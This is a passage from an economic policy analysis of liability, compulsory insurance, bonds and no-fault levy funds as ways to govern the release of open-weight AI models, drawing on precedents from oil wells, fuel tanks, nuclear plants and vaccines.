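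In the example, victims of the open model would receive ten times their losses, and victims of the closed model about 1.7 times. Expected payments would then be $80 million for the open model and $20 million for the closed one, so a strictly liable developer would keep the model closed, as it would if victims could trace every harm. The developer would still ignore the external benefit, E.

To calculate the multiplier, a court has to estimate how much harm went untraced, which open release makes difficult. If the court thought victims could trace 25% of the harm when the true share was 10%, it would multiply damages by four instead of ten. The developer would then expect to pay $32 million for a careful open release. It would publish, because it would lose $12 million by doing so and $20 million by keeping the model closed.

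The US Supreme Court also presumptively limits punitive damages to ten times actual damages, a limit that Calandrillo (2012) considers arbitrary in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*. With ordinary damages added, a victim can receive up to eleven times her loss, which is enough to cover the total harm if victims can trace 10% of it. If they can trace only 5%, the developer expects to pay at most $44 million of the $80 million in harm.

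A multiplier alone does not solve the problem of small claims, because ten times $300 is still less than $5,000. It also gives developers more reason to avoid being traced. If the multiplier stays at ten, a developer that reduces the traced share from 10% to 5% saves $40 million, compared with $4 million without a multiplier.

*The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compares American states with and without punitive damages and finds no significant effect on accident rates, chemical spills or other measures of safety. This finding is a reason to doubt that larger awards will make developers more careful. But it is weaker evidence against the formula, because real awards do not follow it. Polinsky and Shavell note that courts also consider how badly the defendant behaved and how rich it is.

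### Market-share liability

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court faced a similar problem with DES, a drug given to pregnant women that was later linked to cancer in their daughters. The plaintiff could not identify which of the drug's many manufacturers had supplied her mother. The court allowed her to recover from manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market.

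A court could try dividing damages this way for image generators. After leaving out rarely used variants, Hawkins and colleagues counted 10,991 labelled as Stable Diffusion and 4,358 labelled as Flux on two websites. By that measure, Stability AI would pay about 72% of the damages and Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux, about 28%. But most of these variants may never have harmed anyone. A court would need to know how often people used each model to make harmful images, and neither variant counts nor download counts measure this.

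Market share is also a poor basis for dividing liability when some models are safer than others. If a developer with 10% of the market could prevent $40 million of harm by spending $10 million on precautions, its own payments would fall by only $4 million, so it would skip them. To correct this, each developer's share of liability would have to reflect how dangerous its model is, which is hard to determine when nobody can trace the harm.

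Market-share liability could correct the incentive to be untraceable. Under *Sindell*, a manufacturer can avoid paying by showing that it could not have made the product that injured the plaintiff. A closed service with complete logs could show that it had not produced a particular image, but a developer of open weights usually could not. Records would then help a developer defend itself. But open-weight developers might also have to pay for harm done with models whose makers were anonymous or beyond the court's reach.

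### Public enforcement

A government agency can act even when no victim has enough money at stake to sue, and it can penalise carelessness without waiting for harm. If the agency were certain to catch a developer that skipped the $10 million of precautions, a fine slightly above $10 million would be enough to make the developer take them. The agency would not have to trace any harm, but it would have to know which precautions were worthwhile and check the developer's work before release.

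Public enforcement is therefore the most promising of these remedies for improving care. The agency would find it harder to decide whether a developer should publish at all, because it would need to estimate the total harm as well as E. It could learn about misuse of a closed model from the developer's records, but for an open one it would have to rely on surveys like the one by Hawkins and colleagues. It could also act against websites that host deepfake variants, since their operators can see who uploads the variants, but copies would remain on people's computers.

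Better reporting rules would help mainly with hosted services. American online companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to WXXI News, the center wrote in March 2026 that many reports lacked enough information to act on, because the law did not require companies to include it. Congress could require more detail, but when someone runs an open model at home, no company has anything to report. If police already suspect him, they can still search his computer to find out which model he used.

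## Would compulsory insurance correct the incentives?

A developer with $100 million can lose at most that amount if a worm causes $6 billion in damage, whichever liability rule applies. A legislature could therefore require *financial assurance* before anyone publishes a dangerous model, meaning proof, through insurance, a bond or assets, that the developer could pay damages. Insurance makes more money available to victims, and the developer pays for it before anything goes wrong. Whether it also makes the developer more careful depends on what the insurer can see of the developer's precautions.

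### Shavell's analysis of compulsory cover

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studies a rule that lets people do something risky only if their assets and insurance together reach a set amount. Consider someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected loss is $1,000. If they have to buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so they have more reason to consider whether the activity is worth doing.

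People required to insure may also take more care. For an uninsured person with $100,000 in assets, a precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves $100 on average. With $500,000 of cover, the same precaution saves $500 in premiums, provided the insurer can observe it and adjusts the price. If so, a person required to be able to pay damages of z behaves like someone with assets of z.

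If the insurer cannot observe care, careful and careless people pay the same premium, and insurance makes them less careful. If someone with $200,000 might owe $100,000, buying $80,000 of cover leaves them only $20,000 to pay themselves. If they might owe $1 million, an accident ruins them with or without insurance, but a $30,000 premium leaves them with only $170,000 to lose. When care cannot be observed, a requirement to hold a minimum amount of assets may work better, because it does not weaken the incentives of people who meet it, although it excludes everyone else. Shavell shows that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement.

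Suppose a strictly liable start-up with very few assets wants to publish the model in the running example, and E is $200 million. Insurers can tell whether the start-up has taken the $10 million of precautions, and they charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

| Required cover | Premium with precautions ($ million) | Premium without ($ million) | Start-up's choice | Value to society ($ million) |
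|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 16.7 | Publishes without precautions | 130 |
| $1.7 billion | 17 | 28.3 | Publishes with precautions | 160 |
| $3 billion | 30 | 50 | Keeps the model closed | 0 |
| $6 billion | 60 | 100 | Keeps the model closed | 0 |

Full cover costs a careful developer $60 million, three times its $20 million gain, so it prevents a release worth $160 million to society. Cover of between $1.5 billion and $2 billion leads the developer to release carefully, as would assets of its own in the same range.

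A legislature could not rely on finding this range. Its lower limit is the cost of the precautions divided by the fall in the probability of an accident, and its upper limit is the net gain from a careful release divided by the probability of an accident despite the precautions. If the precautions cost $12 million, both limits would be $1.8 billion and there would be no range. If the developer gained $40 million from publishing instead of $30 million, the upper limit would rise to $3 billion. If an insurer added 20% to its premiums for expenses, the range would fall to between $1.25 billion and $1.67 billion, and a requirement of $1.7 billion would stop the release.

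Neither limit depends on E. If E were $10 million, cover of $1.7 billion would still lead to a careful release, which would cost society $30 million, and full cover would be the better requirement. Shavell also finds that the best requirement may be less than full cover, but his reason is that some people whose benefits exceed the harm cannot afford the premium, such as a driver who values a trip highly but has little money. He thinks this matters less for companies, which can borrow against their future profits, so full cover is desirable for them if insurers can observe care. That conclusion does not apply to open weights, because no bank will lend against benefits that the developer will never collect. If the government paid a subsidy equal to E, full cover would give the right result even for a developer with almost no assets.

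If insurers could not observe the precautions, the start-up would skip them once it had bought its policy. Insurers would expect this and charge the higher premium. The start-up would publish carelessly if the required cover was below $1.8 billion and keep the model closed if it was above that, so no level of required cover would lead to a careful release. Insurance could even discourage a developer that would otherwise have been careful. Suppose a law capped liability at $1.7 billion and the developer had that much money. Without insurance, it would take the precautions, because they would cost $10 million and reduce its expected damages by $11.3 million. If it had to insure the whole $1.7 billion with a company that could not observe care, it would save the $10 million by skipping them, and the insurer would pay any damages.

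Under negligence, a high insurance requirement does less damage. If courts and insurers can both recognise a careful developer, it pays almost no premium because it will owe nothing. Any requirement above $600 million, up to and including full cover, then leads the start-up to release its model carefully. But if courts wrongly fault careful developers 40% of the time, full cover costs $24 million and the start-up keeps its model closed.

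Compulsory insurance does not directly change what a rich company chooses, because the company can meet the requirement with its own assets, but it limits what the company can gain by using a subsidiary. Without the requirement, the subsidiary with $100 million could publish without the precautions and gain $28.3 million. If it needed $1.7 billion of cover, it would take the precautions and gain $3 million.

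### Bonds for Texas oil wells

When an oil well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it to keep it from leaking into groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A company can avoid this cost by going bankrupt, which leaves the state responsible for the "orphan" well.

In 2001, Texas passed a law that required every oil and gas producer to post a bond or give similar assurance. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies the law's effects. The requirement applied from each company's first licence renewal after February 2002, and the regulator had already assigned the renewal months. Companies therefore could not choose when the rule applied to them, and for a year only some of them had bonds.

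Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at about 7%. Output from the smallest four-fifths of companies fell by about 5% when they became bonded. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, and Boomhower concludes that some of the rest may have cost society more than it was worth.

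The environmental record improved too. The number of wells abandoned each month by companies leaving the industry fell from about 16 to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a third among the smaller companies, with no clear change among the largest. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) attributes the improvement partly to better practices and partly to the departure of the companies with the worst records. The law thus seems to have affected both care and activity levels.

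The result for blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, is less certain. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%, but this figure only compares Texas before and after the law. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow”* estimates a fall of 51% compared with Louisiana, where the law did not change. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he could not show that the newly bonded companies accounted for the decline.

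Bonds did not end the problem of abandoned wells. The Texas Railroad Commission's *Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025) counts 22,119 wells in violation of the commission's rules in fiscal year 2004 and 22,604 in August 2025, although Texas had about 79,000 more wells by then. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells had no established owner in 2025. These totals include old wells and do not show what the numbers would have been without the law.

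The Texas law shows that financial assurance can change the behaviour of companies that would otherwise escape liability through bankruptcy. But every well eventually needs plugging, and a bond company can estimate the cost. It would be much harder to find someone to guarantee payment for the damage caused by the worm in the running example.

### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

The best evidence that premiums can encourage care comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, new US rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to have $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created state funds to provide it. An owner typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new or badly rusted, and fuel taxes provided most of the funds' money.

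The Michigan and Illinois funds ran out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made tank owners buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states using records of about 236,000 tanks.

| Leaks a year per 100 sites | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
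| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks per 100 sites fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

They attribute the difference to how private insurers set premiums. One insurer charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 extra and saved the owner over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value at the time of purchase. Another insurer refused to cover an unprotected steel system from 1975.

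Michigan started with the highest leak rate and the oldest tanks, so it may have had more room to improve. All three states also had to meet federal equipment standards by the end of 1998. But sites closed at almost the same rate in Michigan as in Illinois, so Michigan's larger improvement did not come simply from having fewer petrol stations.

The study compares insurance priced according to risk with a flat fee, rather than insured owners with uninsured ones. It therefore supports Shavell's point about pricing and gives no reason to expect much from compulsory cover if insurers charge every developer the same premium.

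*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) explains why insurance may work better than two common alternatives. Fines after a leak do little to deter small companies that can declare bankruptcy, and companies may ignore rules that require them to manage their risks. An insurer can inspect a tank before agreeing to cover it, and the owner needs the policy to stay in business.

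### Sharing the cost among nuclear plants

A nuclear accident could cost far more than a leaking fuel tank, so the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines insurance with a promise from every reactor owner to help pay for accidents at other plants.

Each large US nuclear site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of up to about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion. The Price-Anderson Act caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what to do about any damage above it. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and reactor owners have never had to pay into the second layer.

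A similar arrangement could solve one of the problems in the running example. Suppose 20 AI developers each had to carry $1.5 billion of insurance and split any damage above that equally. If one developer's model caused the $6 billion worm, its insurer would pay $1.5 billion and each of the 20 developers would pay $225 million. Victims would recover their full losses. The responsible developer would bear $1.725 billion of the cost, which is within the range that leads to a careful release, since it would gain $2.75 million if it was careful and $1.25 million if it was not.

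The other 19 developers would bear $42.75 million of the expected harm from that release. If E is $200 million, their contribution acts as the missing subsidy and makes a worthwhile release profitable. If E is $10 million, it subsidises a release that should not happen. A small first layer would also weaken the developer's incentive to take care. If the developer insured the first $500 million and paid an equal share of the remaining $5.5 billion, its cost would be only $775 million, and it would publish without precautions.

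If compulsory insurance made AI developers share the cost of one another's accidents, they would have a reason to supervise one another. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, partly because an accident at one plant could hurt them all. AI developers might do the same, but a company that kept its own models closed could object to paying for any open release, however careful.

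A shared pool also needs members that cannot easily leave. A reactor needs a federal licence and stays where it is, so the government knows who must contribute. An AI company could publish a model and then dissolve, and nobody could shut the model down as they could a reactor. Collecting the money in advance would avoid this problem, but it would make the pool more like a levy-financed fund.

### Could an insurer price an open-weight model?

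In 2023, Gopal and colleagues proposed tying a developer's insurance premium to the biological capabilities of the model it released. A model that gave a would-be terrorist more help would cost more to insure. Under Weil's proposal, the amount of required cover, as well as its price, would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

The difference could affect the developer's choice. With a fixed requirement of $1.7 billion, removing dangerous knowledge cuts the premium in the running example from $28.3 million to $17 million. Suppose that under Weil's proposal, a model with this knowledge needed $3 billion of cover and a model without it needed $1.7 billion. Removing the knowledge would then cut the premium from $50 million to $17 million, so the $10 million of precautions would save the developer $33 million in premiums. But if officials mistakenly put the safer model in the $3 billion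 category, it would cost $30 million to insure and the developer would keep it closed. Either proposal could also push developers to remove capabilities that do more good than harm, since an insurer cares only about the claims it might have to pay.

Model weights are easier to insure than fuel tanks in one respect, because a developer takes its precautions before release, whereas a petrol station owner can neglect a tank after buying the policy. An insurer could test the finished model and try to remove its safeguards, as Gopal and colleagues did with Llama 2. If the developer then published exactly the same file, it could not become careless later.

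The insurer would still have to turn the test results into a probability. Tank insurers could learn from thousands of earlier leaks, but nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by open-weight models. Suppose an insurer put the chance of the worm after a careful release between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50. If it charged for the worst case because of this uncertainty, $1.7 billion of cover would cost $34 million instead of $17 million. The developer would then keep the model closed, preventing a release worth $160 million.

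Losses from the worm are also hard to spread. After 1995, Michigan had about 26,000 sites and roughly 670 leaks a year. At an average cost of $125,000, an insurer covering all of them could expect to pay about $83 million, and the total would not vary much. The worm has a lower expected cost, $60 million, but it would cost nothing in most cases and $6 billion in the rest. An insurer that promises even $1.7 billion needs access to that much money. If it had to set aside the full amount and its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for the risk, this would cost $85 million a year, five times the fair premium. Insurers normally avoid such costs by covering many risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time. That is difficult here because one worm could also damage thousands of companies that have cyber insurance with the same insurers.

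Free copying makes it even harder to decide how long the cover should last. Insurers can refuse to renew the policy on an old tank, and the owner then has to replace or remove it. Refusing to renew a policy on published weights would leave the danger unchanged, and the developer might have little reason to keep paying after releasing the model. The law would need to make developers pay in advance for several years of cover. An insurer would then have to predict which tools and data strangers might combine with the model long after the insurer had tested it, and these additions could make a model that had seemed harmless much more useful to criminals.

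### What insurers offer in 2026

Insurers have started to cover some AI risks, but mainly those that resemble familiar business losses. Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy developed by a start-up called Armilla, which pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. An insurer can measure that kind of failure, and a company can stop using a tool that no longer works. The risk that someone will use a downloaded model to commit a crime is harder to measure, and the developer has little power to stop them from using it.

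Ordinary insurance policies have become less certain to cover harm from AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers leave injuries and damage arising from generative AI out of general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for some policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

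The amounts of cover available also seem small compared with the possible harm. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. In the running example, the strictly liable start-up would need five times that much cover, $1.5 billion, before it took precautions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but he worried about a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of claims at once.

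Insurers might offer more cover if the law required developers to buy it. Petrol stations also complained in the 1980s that private cover was expensive or unavailable, and a market had developed by the time Michigan needed one. But insurers of petrol tanks could require better equipment and see whether leaks declined. If developers had to buy cover before insurers were willing to sell it, the law would effectively ban them from publishing the models it applied to.

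### Who would be priced out

Excluding developers with few assets is sometimes the right policy. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) revise Shavell's model for precautions that make an accident less severe instead of less likely. They find that it can be best to ban people from an activity if they could not pay for the harm it causes.

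For open weights, however, such a ban could also eliminate large benefits. In Texas, bigger companies took over most of the production that small ones gave up. But if a university withdraws an unusual research model, companies may have no reason to publish a similar one.

Even a very low insurance requirement would deter the university, which gains only $1 million from publishing. Under strict liability, the premium on $60 million of cover for a careless release would use up its entire gain, and it could not afford the $10 million of precautions needed for a careful release. With E at $200 million, a higher requirement would prevent a careless release worth $101 million to society.

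Individuals face a different problem, because assessing a model can cost much more than the harm it is expected to cause. Suppose a student wants to publish a small translation model with an expected harm of $100, and an insurer charges $50,000 to test it. Compulsory insurance would stop the release of an almost harmless model. Weil's proposal could avoid this by requiring no cover for models without dangerous capabilities, if there were a cheap way to identify them. People who modify a covered model would be harder to exempt, because a small change can remove its safeguards.

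A government or foundation could pay for the insurance when a university's model was worth publishing. If the law required $1.7 billion of cover, a careful release would cost the university $10 million for precautions and $17 million for insurance. The university would gain $1 million from the release, so it would need a grant of $26 million. Society would be $131 million better off than with a closed release. The sponsor would also have a reason to insist on the precautions, because a careless release would cost $28.3 million to insure and raise the grant to $27.3 million.

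## Could a levy and a no-fault fund replace lawsuits?

Compulsory liability insurance still relies on lawsuits, because the insurer pays only if the developer is liable. A legislature could instead use two separate tools to do what a successful lawsuit does. A *no-fault fund* would compensate victims whether or not anyone had been careless, and a levy on each release would give the developer a reason to avoid harm.

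In a lawsuit, the developer compensates the victim, so if a court excuses the developer because its model is so useful, the victim gets nothing. A fund could pay victims in full without making the developer bear the whole cost.

### How large should the levy be?

The ideal levy on a release is

expected harm − E.

| $ million, open release | With precautions | Without precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Levy if E = 10 | 50 | 90 |
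| Developer's payoff if E = 10 | −30 | −60 |
| Levy if E = 200 | −140 | −100 |
| Developer's payoff if E = 200 | 160 | 130 |

After the levy, the developer's payoff equals the value of the release to society. If E is $10 million, a careful developer would owe $50 million for releasing the model, so it keeps the model closed. If E is $200 million, the levy is negative and the government pays a careful developer $140 million to release the model, so the developer releases it.

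The levy encourages precautions only if it is higher for careless releases. If the government paid $140 million for any release with an E of $200 million, the developer would gain $170 million by being careless and $160 million by being careful. The gap between the two levies must exceed the $10 million that the precautions cost, but it doesn't have to be exactly $40 million.

A government that did not want to pay developers could charge nothing for the careful release and $40 million for the careless one. This developer would still publish with precautions, because it would gain $20 million by doing so and lose $10 million by publishing without them. The university that gains only $1 million from publishing would still need a payment to publish.

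A levy also works better than liability on developers with few assets. Shavell (2010) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that an injurer can often pay for expected harm even when it could not pay for the accident itself. For example, a start-up with $100 million can pay a $50 million levy before it releases a model's weights, even though it could not pay for a worm that causes $6 billion in damage.

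However, the ideal levy would not raise enough money to compensate the victims. The developer publishes carefully only if the levy is below $20 million, while the victims' expected losses are $60 million. Taxpayers or other companies would have to supply the rest. The fund would also need access to $6 billion if the worm appeared.

### What existing funds charge and pay

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, partly to stabilise the vaccine market, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) describes how claims work. An official table lists injuries and the period in which symptoms must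 begin. If a claimant's injury fits the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is proof of another cause. Other claimants have to prove causation, but no claimant has to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

By August 2026, the programme had compensated 13,310 claims, dismissed 13,360 and paid about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that runs it. A typical case takes two to three years. Over its life, the programme has paid lawyers about 13 cents for every dollar paid to claimants. This compares well with the product accident lawsuits that Polinsky and Shavell discussed, where legal costs exceeded what victims received. But the 13 cents excludes the government's own costs, and the annual figure had risen to about 45 cents by fiscal year 2025.

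The programme has not completely replaced lawsuits. A claimant who has waited 240 days without a decision can leave and sue the manufacturer, and Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of claimants have withdrawn after that deadline. Most of the plaintiffs in the consolidated federal lawsuits over Merck's Gardasil vaccine went through the programme first.

A no-fault fund can also be very hard to collect from. A separate American programme, which covers vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies, had decided 8,004 claims by June 2026 and found only 149 eligible for compensation (HRSA, *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data*, 2026).

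The vaccine tax does little to encourage safety because it no longer varies with risk. Before 1997, rates ranged from 6 cents a dose for a combined diphtheria and tetanus vaccine to $4.56 for one that also covered whooping cough, according to GovInfo. Now, making a vaccine safer doesn't reduce the tax its manufacturer pays. For claims filed from 2006 to 2024, HRSA's figures show about 3.1 compensated claims per million doses of flu vaccine and 1.2 per million doses of MMR, yet the tax on MMR is three times the tax on flu vaccine. These figures don't account for the size of claims, and compensation does not prove that a vaccine caused an injury. The flat tax matters less for vaccines than it would for open weights, because regulators must approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it.

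The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund keeps liability in place. It pays victims when the company responsible cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from that company (Haykel, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, 2025). A tax of 9 cents a barrel has provided most of the fund's income, raising about $500 million a year (Planetizen, *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Reenacted*, 2018). A shipper pays the same tax whether its tanker is new or in poor condition, so the incentive to take care has to come from liability.

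The oil spill fund's balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). That would cover the damage from the worm in the running example, while the vaccine fund's $4.7 billion would not. But Congress has repeatedly let the oil tax lapse, and it expired again at the end of 2025 (IRS 2026). A levy on AI releases could lapse too, and developers might then publish their most dangerous models before Congress renewed it.

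New Zealand went much further in 1974 by covering almost every accidental injury. Its Accident Compensation Corporation pays for treatment and normally 80% of lost earnings, whoever was at fault, and the law bars most lawsuits for compensation over those injuries. Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers finance the scheme. Victims do not have to identify the product that hurt them, which would greatly help people injured by someone using an untraceable model. But the scheme does not cover property damage, so it would pay nothing for computers that a worm destroyed.

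### Do no-fault schemes make people less careful?

Twelve American states have no-fault car insurance, under which injured drivers claim from their own insurers and can sue only if their injuries are serious enough. Economists have studied whether these laws make drivers careless, often by counting fatal accidents, and their results conflict. *Insurance, Liability, and Accidents* (Landes, 1982) found that fatal accidents increased, particularly in the states that restricted lawsuits most. *Re-Analyses of the Effects of No-Fault Auto Insurance on Fatal Crashes* (Zador and Lund, 1986) found no such increase. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004), which covers 1970 to 1998, found more deaths under no-fault laws.

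Even if the effect on drivers is small, the effect on developers could be larger. A careless driver risks dying in a crash or paying a higher premium after one. A developer that paid a flat levy would face neither risk.

Michigan's fuel tanks are a closer comparison. After Michigan replaced its state fund with risk-based private insurance, leaks fell faster there than in Illinois. This suggests that how a scheme sets its charges matters at least as much as whether payment depends on fault.

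### What to tax when nothing is sold

The taxes on vaccines and oil are easy to collect because companies sell vaccines by the dose and oil by the barrel. When a developer gives model weights away, there are no sales to tax, so a legislature would need another basis for the levy.

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is fairly easy to measure. But a levy on all training compute would not discourage developers from publishing weights, because they would owe the same amount if they kept the model closed. A levy charged only on publication would discourage it, but would still give developers no reason to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, because doing so would not reduce the compute already used.

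A levy based on what the model can do would track expected harm more closely. An assessor could test the model before release, as an insurer might, and charge less if it lacked dangerous knowledge. The assessor would also have to count the benefits of each ability, or the developer would have a reason to remove useful ones, such as finding software flaws.

Downloads are a poor basis because, as with a price per copy, people could avoid the charge by sharing the weights.

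A tax on cloud computing would be better at raising money than at preventing harm. A rate of 0.1% on $60 billion of sales would raise $60 million, enough to cover the expected harm from one careful release. Cloud customers include many of the people who benefit from open models. But the tax would hardly affect a developer's decision to publish, and people who run models at home would not pay it. A legislature could therefore use a cloud tax to finance the fund and a separate levy, based on a model's tested capabilities, to influence release decisions.

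### Who would assess the risk?

Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers properly investigate their models' risks. Such a body could also set the levy. It would have to run its own tests, because a developer that reported a new danger would increase its own levy.

Mistakes matter most when a release is close to breaking even or the assessor greatly underestimates the danger. If E is $10 million and the assessor puts the chance of the worm at 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 100, it estimates the expected harm at $20 million and charges $10 million. The developer then gains $10 million from a release that costs society $30 million. When E is $200 million, the assessor could overcharge the careful developer by more than $100 million without stopping the release.

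Haykel, who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers the lack of data on AI accidents a critical obstacle to a no-fault fund. Without that data, officials could easily collect too little to pay victims or so much that they discouraged useful work. He suggests a national system for reporting incidents and small trials in areas such as AI agents that handle money. He also warns that if joining were voluntary, the safest developers would stay out to avoid paying for everyone else's accidents. A simpler reason to make the levy compulsory for open weights is that a developer planning a careless release would never volunteer to pay it.

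*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed fund, modelled on vaccine compensation, to pay people harmed by AI systems in *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies test products under official supervision with temporary exemptions from some rules. A sandbox would be a sensible place for officials to learn how to handle claims, but they would learn less about open weights, because people can use a published model outside the sandbox.

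A 2026 draft bill from Senator Sanders's office would set up a public wealth fund to share the gains from AI, not to compensate people AI has injured.

### How would claimants show that AI was involved?

A fund could help victims who know that AI harmed them but not which model did it. A woman who finds a fake sexual picture of herself could show that it was artificial, and the fund could pay her without identifying the developer. Officials could draw up a list of such harms, like the vaccine table, and presume that AI caused them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes growing support for similar presumptions in lawsuits, which would require the developer to prove that its system was not defective or dangerous.

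Fraud is harder to cover because the fund may not be able to tell which losses involved AI. In the earlier example of 200,000 people who lose $300 each, a fund that could handle each claim for $30 would spend $6 million on administration, compared with $1 billion for separate lawsuits. But if another 800,000 people lost the same amount to fraud that involved no AI and the fund could not tell the two groups apart, it would pay out $300 million instead of $60 million. Paying everyone a fifth of their loss would keep the total at $60 million, but the victims of AI fraud would get only $60 each. New Zealand avoids this problem for physical injuries by covering nearly all accidents, but covering all fraud would make the fund much larger and give people less reason to be careful.

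The fund would also need a rule for closed models. If it compensated the victims of every fake picture but charged only the developers of open weights, those developers would pay for harm that closed services had caused.

### Charging foreign and anonymous developers

A fund can pay victims even if the developer is abroad, bankrupt or unknown. This is an important advantage over lawsuits. Weil notes that courts may struggle to collect from foreign developers with few assets in the country where the injury happened. Those developers are also harder to influence with a levy.

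The government could charge whoever first made the model available in the country, much as the oil tax covered imported petroleum. A website would have to check that someone had paid the levy before it hosted the weights. If nobody had, the website would probably refuse to host them rather than pay, because it would earn far less than $50 million from one free model. A company that wanted to use the model could pay the levy instead, but its competitors would then benefit without paying.

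People could still share the weights directly, and the fund would then pay for harm from models on which no one had paid the levy. The oil spill fund similarly covers spills from cargo ships, which do not pay the tax, according to Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire*.

### Liability or a tax on risk?

Shavell's main argument for liability is that a court has to measure only the harm that happens, while a tax authority has to predict it. He uses the example of an oil tanker, whose danger depends on the strength of its hull, the training of its crew and the fishing grounds along its route. A tax on each barrel ignores these factors. If officials cannot observe them, the best they can do is charge every injurer for the average harm, which is too much for the safer ones and too little for the more dangerous ones.

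Imagine ten models, each with an E of $30 million and a net gain to its developer of $20 million. Five have an expected harm of $10 million and five have an expected harm of $110 million, but officials cannot tell which is which. The average harm is $60 million, so the levy is $30 million. That exceeds the developers' gain, so they publish nothing, and society loses five releases worth $40 million each. If the developers knew the risks and could pay for any accident, strict liability with a subsidy of $30 million would lead them to publish only the safer models. They would gain $40 million from publishing a safer model and lose $60 million from publishing a dangerous one.

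Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution*, uses this reasoning to explain why governments tax pollution but mostly leave other accidents to liability. Weil, who used to advocate carbon taxes, applies the same contrast to AI on AXRP. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, and nobody can trace a flood to one driver. But two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in danger, and a particular system will usually cause the harm. He would rather tax unsafe AI than AI in general, and he thinks people will know more about how dangerous a system is after it has failed.

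The point about tracing is weaker for open weights, because victims often cannot identify the model a criminal used. Weil also argues that if officials could assess a model's danger accurately before release, they could decide whether to allow it, although he accepts that a tax might still help when the benefits are uncertain. In the running example, officials might know the expected harm and E but not the developer's own gain. With E at $10 million and a $50 million levy, the developer would publish only if its net gain exceeded the levy, which is the right test.

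A common reply to Weil is that liability also requires someone to estimate the risk. His punitive damages depend on juries choosing between rival experts, and his compulsory insurance depends on insurers setting a price and regulators deciding how much cover each model needs. This reply is strong for disasters that would bankrupt the developer, where Weil relies on juries, insurers and regulators. It is weaker for accidents the developer can pay for, because the developer has to estimate the risk rather than the government.

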